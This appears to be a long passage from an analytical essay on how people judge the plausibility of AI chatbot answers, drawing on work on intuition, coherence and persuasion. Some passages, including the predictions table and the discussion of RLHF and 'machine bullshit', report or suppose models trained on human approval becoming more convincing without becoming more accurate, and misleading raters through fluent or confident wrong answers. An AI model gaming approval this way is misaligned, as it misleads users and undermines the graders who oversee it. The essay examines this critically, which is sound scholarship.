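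Researchers can measure that illusion by comparing judges' verdicts with reference answers. Epistemia is harder to test, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that it persists even when a system is accurate. They see the harm as readers skipping the work of evaluation. A chatbot that never made a mistake would still cause epistemia, although a judge who accepted all its answers would never be wrong. Evidence about false acceptances therefore can't settle their claim about epistemia. It could settle their claim that models' answers often come to feel more reliable faster than they become more reliable, but they offer no data for this. A test would have to compare how often judges accept wrong answers from weaker and stronger models.

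The claim that chatbots produce "bullshit" also concerns how the text is produced. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in this sense, because it predicts likely words and is indifferent to whether they are true. Magnus takes the same view. Whether it is correct depends partly on the definition. If a bullshitter must also intend to mislead people about what he is doing, a chatbot qualifies only if it has intentions. It qualifies much more easily if indifference is enough.

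In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a critic argues that the Glasgow researchers misunderstand both the philosophy and the technology, and that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of how indifferent a model is to truth, and finds that RLHF makes models more indifferent. If indifference can vary like this, it can't follow simply from the fact that models predict words.

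Even if a chatbot were completely indifferent to the truth, a judge could not tell from that how often its answers are wrong. A student who bluffs through a seminar may get most things right if he has read enough summaries. The shop's website that Magnus trusts has no concern for truth either, but he can rely on it because someone has connected it to the shop's stock records. A judge needs to know whether anything similarly connects a chatbot's answers to the facts.

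### Whether a chatbot models anything besides language

Magnus thinks the connection between plausibility and accuracy is missing in a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot has a model only of discourse. He imagines training a language model on records of chess games and everything people have written about chess. It might play decently for a while, but eventually it would make an illegal move, or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of moving a piece.

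Kenneth Li and collaborators trained a GPT-style model on written records of the board game Othello. It became good at suggesting legal moves, and they found evidence that it represented the state of the board when it did so. This seems to count against Magnus's view, but he replies that the model was trained only on games. A chatbot asked for an Othello move may also be influenced by histories of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play. He says the chatbot has, at most, a "virtual model" of the board inside its model of discourse.

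This reply concedes a lot, because if written records can give a model a working representation of a board, then a model trained on text can represent something other than text. The remaining question is how often such representations determine a chatbot's answers, which the chess and Othello examples don't show. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations of a sentence from false ones, because the model draws both from the same probability distribution. That doesn't follow, because a single distribution can still favor some outcomes, as a loaded die favors sixes. If people write true things more often than false ones, a model that learns from their writing may well give true continuations higher probabilities, at least on subjects where most writers get the facts right.

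Judges don't need to wait for this dispute to end, because Magnus's conclusion about style follows from a much weaker premise, that a model writes its wrong answers as fluently and in as expert a style as its right ones. That could be true of a model with an excellent representation of the world. A television weather presenter relies on detailed models of the atmosphere, but speaks just as smoothly when the forecast is wrong. The premise could also be false of a device that represents very little. If a kitchen scale's display flickers when the battery is low, the flicker warns users that the reading may be wrong.

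The premise amounts to saying that a model's answers fail Reber and Unkelbach's condition. It concerns only how an answer reads. To see what it leaves open, let $R$ mean that an answer is right and $W$ that it is wrong, let $S$ mean that it reads as an expert would write it, and let $K$ mean that its content fits what the judge knows. If style and fit are independent of each other among right answers, and also among wrong ones, then

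$$\frac{P(R \mid S, K)}{P(W \mid S, K)} = \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid W)} \times \frac{P(K \mid R)}{P(K \mid W)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(W)}$$

The premise sets the fraction for style to 1, but the fraction for fit can take any value, depending on the judge. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a pharmacist finds that 80% of its right answers about medicines fit what she knows, as do 40% of its wrong ones. An answer that reads well and fits her knowledge then has a 75% chance of being right. For a patient who knows nothing about medicines, right and wrong answers fit equally well, so the chance stays at 60% however convincing the answer feels.

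Magnus quotes Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun's observation that chatbots' answers often contain errors "obvious to an expert but easy to miss for anyone else". This is what one would expect if judges can detect errors from their own knowledge but not from an answer's style. The observation is not a measurement, however, and the fraction for style needn't be exactly 1. If a model hedged more when it was wrong, judges who noticed the hedging would have some evidence of error.

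### What a good track record justifies

Someone could accept all this and still think it reasonable to believe chatbots. If a model gets 95% of questions about European capitals right, a user who asks for the capital of Slovenia has good reason to believe the answer, even if the model's wrong answers read exactly like its right ones. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory goes further, suggesting that it may sometimes be more rational to trust a bot than another person. People also make mistakes, and some lie.

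Magnus objects to reasoning from a track record because he doubts that a single figure for a chatbot's reliability means much. The figure depends on the system, the date, the topic and even the wording of the question, and developers may change a system between uses. A narrower figure, such as the one for European capitals, could still be meaningful, but users seldom have one for the kind of question they are asking.

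A model's overall accuracy can mislead users about its answers to particular kinds of questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 882 of 900 common questions and 50 of 100 obscure ones. Its overall accuracy is about 93%, but 50 of its 68 mistakes are on the obscure questions. If all 1,000 answers read equally well, a user who relies on the overall figure will be far too confident in the answers to obscure questions. She may judge accuracy better from her question than from the answer, since she can often tell whether the question is obscure.

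Anyone who replies by citing a track record also concedes the main point. A judge who relies on a track record may usually be right, but like Nora, who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, she can't use her feeling about a particular answer to tell whether it is right. This might not matter if she wants the year a film came out and can accept an occasional error, but a nurse who needs the dose of a drug wants to know whether this particular answer is wrong.

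Some philosophers would add that a good track record is not enough for knowledge. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI is an unsafe source, and that we therefore can't gain knowledge by trusting it. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket will lose is very probably right, but many philosophers deny that she knows it, because she could easily have been wrong. One can agree with Pritchard about knowledge and still think it reasonable to act on an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

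### When intuition deserves trust

The pharmacist and the patient read the same answers, but only the pharmacist's sense of plausibility separates the right ones from the wrong ones. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer a general account of such differences. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions misled them, while Klein had studied people whose intuitions served them well, such as fire crew commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they mostly agreed.

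They start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. Something in a situation reminds an expert of patterns she has stored in memory, and these give her the answer, often before she can say what she noticed. This is why nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

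If intuition is recognition, two conditions must hold before it deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler connect the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, pointing out that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A sick baby shows early signs, and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Long-term political forecasts fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

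In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he passed on the disease and his hunches kept coming true. They also think that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

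A person can't tell from the strength of an intuition whether it comes from skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so weak but repetitive evidence can make people very sure. They recommend looking instead at whether the environment is regular and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. So a judge's strong sense that an AI answer is plausible is not itself a reason to think her judgment is reliable.

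Part of the evidence for skilled intuition is weaker than it looks, because researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their peers, and peers can share a mistaken idea of good performance. The account also concerns professionals who judge fires, patients and markets. Experiments would have to show whether it extends to people who judge a machine's answers, although nothing in the idea of recognition seems to rule that out.

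### The conditions applied to a person who grades AI answers

Suppose an AI company pays Priya to rate answers on many subjects. The first condition is met only if something in a wrong answer shows that it is wrong. Computer code often contains such a sign, for example a variable that the program uses but never defines. But in a short biography of a little-known composer, a wrong year of birth looks like the right one, and no amount of practice would teach Priya to spot it from the text. She would have to know the right year or a fact that conflicts with the wrong one, such as the date of the composer's first concert.

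The cues can also go out of date. Priya might learn that one model's made-up references tend to have suspiciously general titles, and then the developers might release a version whose made-up references look more realistic. A nurse has less of this problem, because the signs of infection in babies don't change every few months.

Feedback is probably the greater difficulty. If Priya goes straight from one rating to the next answer, she never learns whether she was right. If the company tells her how often she agrees with other graders, she may learn to predict their votes, which is a different skill. If those graders prefer long answers whether or not they are correct, each report of high agreement would strengthen her own preference for length. And if the company trains its next model on her ratings, that model will give her more of what she approves of, and she may conclude that the answers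 are improving, much as the physician's hunches seemed to come true.

Experience judging people's writing may not help someone judge AI answers. A teacher who has marked essays for thirty years has had plenty of practice and feedback, and has probably learned that pupils who explain something clearly usually understand it. If Magnus is right about style, that lesson no longer holds when a chatbot writes the essay. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, he is describing a change in the environment that removes a valid cue, and people who learned the old environment well may rely on that cue the most.

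A judge can also be skilled at assessing one aspect of an answer but not another. A programmer may have a good sense of whether code will run but a poor sense of whether it is secure, because she may not learn of a security flaw until someone exploits it.

The view that plausibility depends on the judge therefore requires a judge who knows the subject independently of the AI. Someone who has learned about a subject only from a chatbot will find that its later answers fit what she knows, including those that repeat its earlier mistakes. Data on how well experts judge AI answers will show how much independent knowledge helps in practice.

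### Checking an answer and producing one

For some tasks, it is much easier to recognize a right answer than to find one. Kahneman and Klein give an example from a test in which people look for a word that goes with three others. Few people can quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone who hears "sky" can tell that it is right. They can check it against three words they already know (skydive, skylight and skyrocket). In a case like this, a judge's immediate sense that an answer is right is excellent evidence, even if she could never have found the answer herself.

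Checking a long-term forecast is no easier than making one. If a chatbot predicts that a certain government will fall within ten years, a judge who can't wait to find out can only make her own forecast and compare the two. If Tetlock's experts couldn't make such forecasts better than newspaper readers, there is little reason to expect them to be better at picking out the correct ones.

Many answers contain both kinds of task. Suppose a chatbot summarises the law on a tenant's rights. A solicitor can look up each case it cites in a minute or two, but she may have to do the research herself to find out whether it left out an important one.

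People also skip easy checks. Kahneman and Klein describe Shane Frederick's research on a puzzle about a bat and a ball with a combined price of $1.10. The bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the one that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. About half the students at top universities and 90% at somewhat less selective ones got the puzzle wrong. A judge who reads "10 cents" in a chatbot's answer might be more suspicious than someone who thought of it herself, or she might accept it because it is the answer she would have given.

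This limits what one can conclude from a task being easy to check. An easy check helps only if something makes the judge do it, or if it happens automatically, as it does with "sky". When an answer already seems right, she has little reason to check it.

### What each view predicts

The three views imply different results on five testable points, and they are hardest to tell apart on expertise. Magnus accepts that knowledge helps judges spot some wrong answers, so on that point he is close to the view that plausibility depends on the judge. The clearest test between the two is whether judges who know a subject well can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones just by reading them.

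| Point | Plausibility is evidence | Plausibility fails for AI answers | Plausibility depends on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Answers that hang together are more often right | A model's wrong answers hang together as well as its right ones | Coherence helps when the judge has independent knowledge of some part of the answer |
| Fluency, length and confident wording | Well-written answers get higher ratings and are more often right | Good writing raises ratings of right and wrong answers alike | Good writing sways judges most on subjects they know least about |
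| Judges' confidence | Confidence is clearly higher for right answers | Confidence is almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones | Confidence separates right from wrong where the judge has had practice and feedback |
| Training on human approval | Models become more accurate | Models become more convincing, and judges accept more wrong answers | Accuracy improves where judges can spot errors, and false acceptances rise where they can't |
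| Expertise, time and tools | They help, but ordinary judges already do fairly well | Rereading helps little, and judges need outside sources | They help most where checking is easier than producing |

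## Whether an answer's coherence is a sign of its truth

Someone who asks a chatbot about a little-known composer probably has no biography at hand to compare with the answer. She can still check whether the dates run in order and whether the composer was old enough to have written the works listed. These checks let her judge the answer's coherence, which is how well its parts fit and support one another. But she wants to know its correspondence, which is whether its claims match the facts.

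Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, credits Kenneth Hammond with bringing this distinction into the study of judgement and decision-making. Hammond used it to sort the tests that researchers apply to people's judgements. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 30% chance passes a test of coherence because the two numbers add up to 100%. A researcher would test for correspondence by counting how often it rains on the days she says 70%. Her numbers could add up every day and still be far from the real frequency. Hammond thought psychologists disagreed about how good human judgement is partly because some compared it with the rules of logic and probability, while others compared it with what actually happened.

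A judge who doesn't know the facts can't check an answer against them, so she has to rely on its coherence. If the answer contradicts itself, she can infer that at least one of its claims is wrong. If it doesn't, she can infer much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections to relying on coherence alone. A set of beliefs could fit together without having any connection to the world, and other sets could fit together equally well but conflict with the first. For example, a chatbot could write two biographies of a composer, each consistent throughout, that give his birth year as 1842 and 1857. The judge couldn't tell from their coherence which year, if either, is right.

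Most philosophers who think coherence justifies beliefs respond by giving some beliefs, usually those closest to observation, a special role. The practical question is then how much coherence adds to claims that already have some credibility.

### When agreement makes a claim more probable

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard example in 1946. Several witnesses, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same story. A witness who is lying or mistaken could tell a great many false stories, so several such witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance. The best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

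Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 60% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent people at random. If one witness names Steve, the probability that Steve did it is 60%. Now take 1,000 such cases, each with two witnesses who have never spoken to each other. Both name the culprit in 360 cases. Both are wrong in 160, but they name the same innocent person in only a ninth of those, or about 18. So they agree in about 378 cases and are right in 360 of them, which is 95%. With $n$ equally likely options and witnesses who are right with probability $p$, the formula is

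$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{they agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + \dfrac{(1-p)^2}{n-1}}$$

Agreement is weaker evidence when mistakes tend to coincide. If there are only two suspects, two mistaken witnesses must name the same person, so agreement raises the probability that the named person is guilty from 60% to only 69%.

The argument requires the witnesses to be independent, meaning that someone who already knows who did it can't use one witness's report to predict the other's. Each witness must also have some credibility alone. The philosopher Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would be convincing even if their individual reports were worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson that he was wrong, at least on the usual definitions of independence and worthlessness. In the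 example, a witness who picks a suspect by lottery is right 10% of the time, and when two such witnesses agree, the formula still gives a 10% chance that they are right.

Copying removes the benefit of agreement too. Suppose Anna names Steve, and Ben repeats what she said. He would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, so the probability that she is right stays at 60%. If Ben copies Anna just one time in ten and otherwise judges for himself, they are right in 87% of the cases where they agree, compared with 95% if he never copies. If he copies her half the time, the figure is 70%.

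### Why more detail can make an account less probable

Lewis's witnesses all make the same claim, but a chatbot's answer usually makes many different ones, and any of them could be wrong. If an answer contains five details, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is $0.95^5$, or 77%. With ten details it is 60%. Details in a real answer often depend on each other, so the figure for five could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It can't be higher than 95%, because the whole answer can't be more probable than any one of its parts.

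People often find an account more believable when it has more details, because the details can make it more coherent. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. For the same reason, a biography that gives a composer a strict teacher and a feud with a rival could seem more believable than a bare list of dates, although it has more ways to be wrong.

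In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used the same rule of probability to argue that coherence is not a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their argument with a simpler example. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true, since a bird that can't fly might be an ostrich rather than a penguin.

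Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that the comparison leaves out some of the evidence, because Rick's report is itself a reason to believe what he says. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 480 birds that fly, 15 penguins, 5 other flightless birds, 20 bats, and 480 animals that neither fly nor are birds. Jane and Carl are each right 80% of the time. Rick names the right kind of animal 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong kinds at random. Before anyone reports, Tweety has a 2% chance of being a flightless bird and a 1.5% chance of being a penguin. After Jane and Carl report, the chance that both their claims are true is about 8%. After Rick reports as well, the chance that all three are true is about 71%.

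The rise depends on Rick being another independent source. If Jane made all three claims, and mentioned the penguin only to explain why her bird couldn't fly, the story would become more coherent without any new evidence for it. A chatbot that adds an explanation to its own answer is more like Jane than Rick, because the explanation and the answer come from the same source.

*On Behalf of the Coherentist* offers another defense of coherence, suggesting that people want true beliefs rather than a system of beliefs with no mistakes. For AI answers, which figure matters depends on what the judge wants to do. Driving directions with one wrong turn may be useless, so she needs the 77% figure. If she asks for five restaurants and one has closed, she can go to another, so she should use the 95% figure.

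### Olsson's impossibility result

Even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, a more coherent set of reports may not be more probable. To investigate this, philosophers needed a way to measure coherence. Two of the simplest measures, for claims $A$ and $B$, are

$$C_1 = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)} \qquad\qquad C_2 = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

$C_1$ measures how far the claims overlap, and $C_2$, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed, measures how striking their agreement is. Suppose again that ten suspects are equally likely. If two witnesses both say "Steve did it", $C_1$ is 1 and $C_2$ is 10. If both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", $C_1$ is still 1 but $C_2$ falls to 3.3, because the witnesses agree on something less specific.

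Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved that no measure of this kind can both distinguish between such cases and always give the more probable reports the higher score. Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book of that name, lists four assumptions behind the result:

- Each source has some credibility of its own.
- The sources are independent, given the facts.
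- The coherence of a set of reports depends only on the probabilities of the claims in them, and not on who makes the claims.
- Coherence counts as a sign of truth only if the more coherent set is more probable whenever everything independent of coherence, such as the reliability of the sources, is equal.

In Olsson's proof, each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. Let $r$ be the chance that a witness is reliable and $h$ the probability of the claim before anyone reports it. A reliable witness makes the claim only if it is true. An unreliable one makes it with probability $h$ whether it is true or not. If two witnesses make the same claim, then

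$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{both reports}) = \frac{\bigl(h + r(1-h)\bigr)^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

Here is what the formula gives for the two claims about Steve:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Both say "Steve" | Both say "Steve, Martin or David" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

The broader claim is more likely to be true when the witnesses are probably unreliable, but the narrower claim is more likely when they have an even chance of being reliable, because two unreliable witnesses would rarely both say "Steve". A measure that depends only on the claims gives the same scores in both rows, so if it scores one pair of reports above the other, it is wrong in one of the rows. $C_2$ is wrong in the top row. $C_1$ is not wrong in either row, but only because it gives every case of full agreement the same score, so it can't help compare such cases. Bovens and Stephan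 Hartmann had published a similar result in 2003, using sets of three different claims.

Huemer doubts some of the assumptions. One witness repeating an unlikely story doesn't make it more coherent, but several people each telling it does seem to be an impressive example of coherence. The claims are the same in both cases, so coherence may depend partly on who makes them. Huemer also points out that $C_2$ does rise with the probability of truth if the initial probability of each claim stays fixed. Olsson doesn't allow those probabilities to be held fixed, because they help determine how coherent the claims are.

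The result also excludes only a strict rule. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that for almost all well-known measures of coherence, more coherent sets are more probable in most cases. Coherence could still be a useful rule of thumb. How much weight it deserves depends on how reliable and independent the sources are, and a judge can't learn that from how well the claims fit together.

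### One answer has one writer

A language model chooses each word of an answer based on the words before it. If it has given the composer's birth year as 1842, it will probably say he entered a conservatoire around 1860, because in biographies composers tend to enter one at about eighteen. If 1842 is wrong, 1860 is probably wrong too, but the two dates still fit. Like Ben's agreement with Anna, this fit would have occurred whether or not the earlier date was right. A judge who thought the birth year had a 60% chance of being correct shouldn't become more confident because the rest of the paragraph agrees with it.

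Olsson notes that agreement between witnesses is worthless as evidence when they have worked out their story together. He raises a similar concern about memory, which Huemer thinks is fair. Someone who seems to remember one event is more likely to "remember" others consistent with it, so her memories are not independent evidence about her past.

The comparison with copying is not exact, because Ben's report adds nothing to Anna's, whereas 1860 is a new claim that a judge might be able to check. If she knows that the conservatoire opened in 1875, she has found a mistake. A model that builds on an early error therefore gives a knowledgeable judge more chances to catch it, but this doesn't help a judge who knows nothing about the period.

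A model also learns from many writers. Its claims about the composer's birth and his first opera may come from separate texts, and if so, their agreement is some evidence that they are true, as Anna and Ben's is when Ben only sometimes copies. Models also contradict themselves at times, which they couldn't do if each claim simply followed from the one before. Avoiding contradiction is therefore a test that an answer can fail. But if most wrong answers pass it, failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it, as with Magnus's sniff test. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that signs of incoherence in our beliefs are often a good reason to reconsider them.

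Asking the question again in a new conversation stops the model from fitting its answer to what it wrote before. If it was guessing, it may well guess differently the second time, so a matching answer is some evidence that the answer is right. If it learned a common misconception, it will probably repeat it. In the witness example, two matching answers would count as evidence somewhere between a copied report (60%) and an independent one (95%). Magnus, who thinks asking one chatbot several times is little better than asking it once, is right about misconceptions but probably too pessimistic about guesses.

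Some answers, such as proofs, need little more than coherence to be correct. If a proof's premises are true and every step follows from the steps before it, the conclusion is true. But for most questions people ask chatbots, a correct answer also has to match facts outside the text.

### How supporting arguments change plausibility ratings

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and these can make even a wrong answer part of a coherent story. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how such reasons affect people's ratings of plausibility. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and used the reference answer and one wrong answer to each. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a short argument for each of the 200 answers and another against it.

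One question was about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the reference answer was "bedroom". The argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private, and the argument against it was that people in many households share one. Neither contained any information about the person. Palta and colleagues point out that such arguments introduce no new evidence and only draw attention to circumstances that would matter if they applied.

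People in the United States rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). They saw the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The table gives the average ratings. The averages for no argument are calculated from the changes that Palta and colleagues report.

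| Argument shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Social: gap | General: right | General: wrong | General: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, while opposing arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. Right answers always got higher average ratings than wrong ones with the same kind of argument, but every kind of argument narrowed the gap. On the social questions, wrong answers with a supporting argument got slightly higher ratings than right answers with an opposing one (2.81 against 2.72). The length of the arguments made almost no difference.

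GPT-4o argued for and against every answer, so having a supporting argument was no evidence that an answer was right. The quality of the arguments could have been evidence if the model had argued better for right answers than for wrong ones. In that case, reading the supporting arguments should have widened the gap between right and wrong answers, but the gap shrank by more than 40%. Showing people both arguments didn't restore it, though the two sides couldn't respond to each other as they would in a full debate.

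Oddly, supporting arguments lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may take this to mean that it is only plausible. Part of the drop could also reflect differences between the two groups of raters, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Such differences wouldn't explain the gap between ratings with supporting and opposing arguments, which was about 0.9 points or more for wrong answers on both sets of questions.

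In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler argued that people become more confident that something is true when they explain or imagine how it could be, because they treat it as true while doing so and this affects how they see the evidence. In much of the research he reviewed, people came up with the explanation themselves. The ratings of wrong answers suggest that reading a model's explanation can have a similar effect, though the drop in ratings for right answers doesn't fit this pattern.

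The arguments had a strikingly large effect on common-sense questions, given how much most adults know about everyday life. Participants' knowledge kept their ratings of right answers above those of wrong ones, but the arguments still changed the ratings. However, the study can't establish how much such arguments affect judgements of accuracy, because common-sense questions rarely have a single true answer and the reference answer is meant to be the one that people find most plausible. Arguments about a date or a drug dose might have less effect on someone who knows the figure, and more on someone who doesn't.

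### Crosswords and outside constraints

The philosopher Susan Haack compares justifying beliefs to solving a crossword. An entry has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. The crossing entries add evidence that doesn't depend on the first clue, because each has a clue of its own.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had 350 online workers try to solve one of five crosswords with help from a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of four language models, all much weaker than today's. The models often gave wrong answers in clear, confident language. When a user asked which vice president had resigned from office, one model answered Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. The correct answer was Spiro Agnew. Both surnames would fit in five squares, but they don't have the same letter in any position, so a single correct crossing letter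 would rule Nixon out.

Lee and colleagues suggest that these constraints may have helped users catch wrong suggestions more quickly. They didn't test this, and their results show that any protection was limited. Users of the model that people found most helpful got 63% of letters right on average, the highest of the four models, but its lead was statistically significant on only one puzzle. On another puzzle, its users were significantly less accurate, even though they were more likely to call it helpful. Users of a smaller model found it clearer than two others, yet had the lowest accuracy. A proper test would give people the same clues and suggestions with and without a grid, and compare how many wrong suggestions they accept.

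The chatbot in this study also differed from one that writes a whole paragraph, because it received only the user's latest message. Unless the user typed in the letters already in the grid, the chatbot couldn't fit a suggestion to them, and a wrong suggestion could match the correct crossing letters only by luck. A model writing a biography has its earlier text as input, so it can make every later date consistent with a wrong birth year.

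## What fluency, length and confident wording do to judges

A chatbot can give the same birth year for a composer in four words or in a friendly paragraph with a heading, two bullet points and a reference. If judges rate the paragraph higher, they may like the writing, or they may have noticed that this chatbot's longer answers tend to be better. To find out which, a researcher has to change the wording while keeping the facts the same, and ideally also change the facts while keeping the wording the same.

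Few studies vary style and accuracy independently. Some use only wrong answers, so they can show that a style makes people believe more wrong answers, but not whether it also makes them believe more correct ones. Others analyse votes on whatever the models happened to write, where style and accuracy may go together. The size of a style effect also means little unless it is compared with the effect of being correct. A half-point gain for eloquence on a five-point scale is a serious problem if being correct also adds half a point, but a minor one if being correct adds three.

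### Eloquent mistakes and curt correct answers

Communication scientists at Radboud University showed chats about *The Lord of the Rings* to people who had passed a quiz on it. The chatbot was either eloquent or curt, and either correct or hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact). According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

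Participants rated an eloquent chatbot that got its facts wrong just as highly as a curt one that got them right. Relative to a curt, inaccurate chatbot, then, eloquence affected ratings as much as accuracy did. This doesn't show how large either effect was, because the two ratings would also match if participants had rated all four combinations of eloquence and accuracy alike, in which case both effects would be zero. "Just as highly" may also mean only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which can happen in a small sample even when there is a real one.

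These participants had passed a quiz, so they knew something about the subject. If style sways people most on subjects they know least about, it should have mattered less here. But passing a quiz doesn't guarantee that a reader could catch every mistake in the chats, since someone can know who destroyed the Ring without knowing the name of a minor character's horse. The participants also rated the system, so a reader might spot an error about the horse and still consider the chatbot credible on everything else.

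Judges may still discriminate quite well between right and wrong answers even if eloquence raises their ratings as much as accuracy does. Suppose a judge adds one point to her rating when an answer is right and $s$ points when it is eloquent, and nothing else affects her. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are eloquent. Her AUC is the probability that she rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The two answers have the same style in half of such pairs, and only the right one is eloquent in another quarter. She rates the right answer higher in all of these. In the remaining quarter, only the wrong answer is eloquent. If $s = 1$, she rates those two answers equally, and her AUC is $0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25$, or about 0.88. If $s$ is greater than 1, she rates the wrong answer higher in those pairs, and her AUC is 0.75.

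So a judge who cares more about eloquence than accuracy would still rank three in four pairs correctly if eloquence were unrelated to accuracy. She would rank every pair wrongly if all the wrong answers were eloquent and all the right ones curt. If a single model wrote every answer eloquently, she would rank every pair correctly, because each answer would get the same bonus. But she might accept many more wrong answers than she would from a curt model, since the bonus could raise their ratings above her threshold for acceptance.

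*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave incorrect information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. Participants found the highly conversational chatbot more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

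Liao and Sundar explain the result with the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition. A conversational style seems to weaken this assumption. A user who would normally doubt a machine's advice about chemotherapy might doubt it less if the machine talks much as a doctor would.

Because the chatbot was always wrong, the experiment can't compare the effect of style with that of accuracy. McVerry also reports the direction of the effect but not its size. If conversational wording raised the ginger claim's average rating from 1.5 to 2 on a seven-point scale, people would trust the claim more, as Liao says, but almost nobody would believe it. A rise from 3.5 to 4.5 would be much more worrying.

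The experiment also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click one if they wanted to, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, which could partly explain their lower trust, but this doesn't apply to those who were required to click.

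### Confident wording

A conversational answer can still be tentative, so confident wording needs separate testing. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive outputs and asked paid judges to mark the errors in them. The judges were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive outputs. This is worse than a preference for confident writing, because the judges were missing errors they had been asked to find. The researchers also found that judges' overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

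Confidence can also put people off. In a study at Aalborg University with 24 participants, people generally rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible, and more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But some became suspicious when it seemed too sure of itself, especially if it couldn't support its claims, and others thought it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. If confident wording raises trust in most people and lowers it in a few, averaging their ratings will hide this disagreement and make the effect look small, even though nearly everyone responds to the wording.

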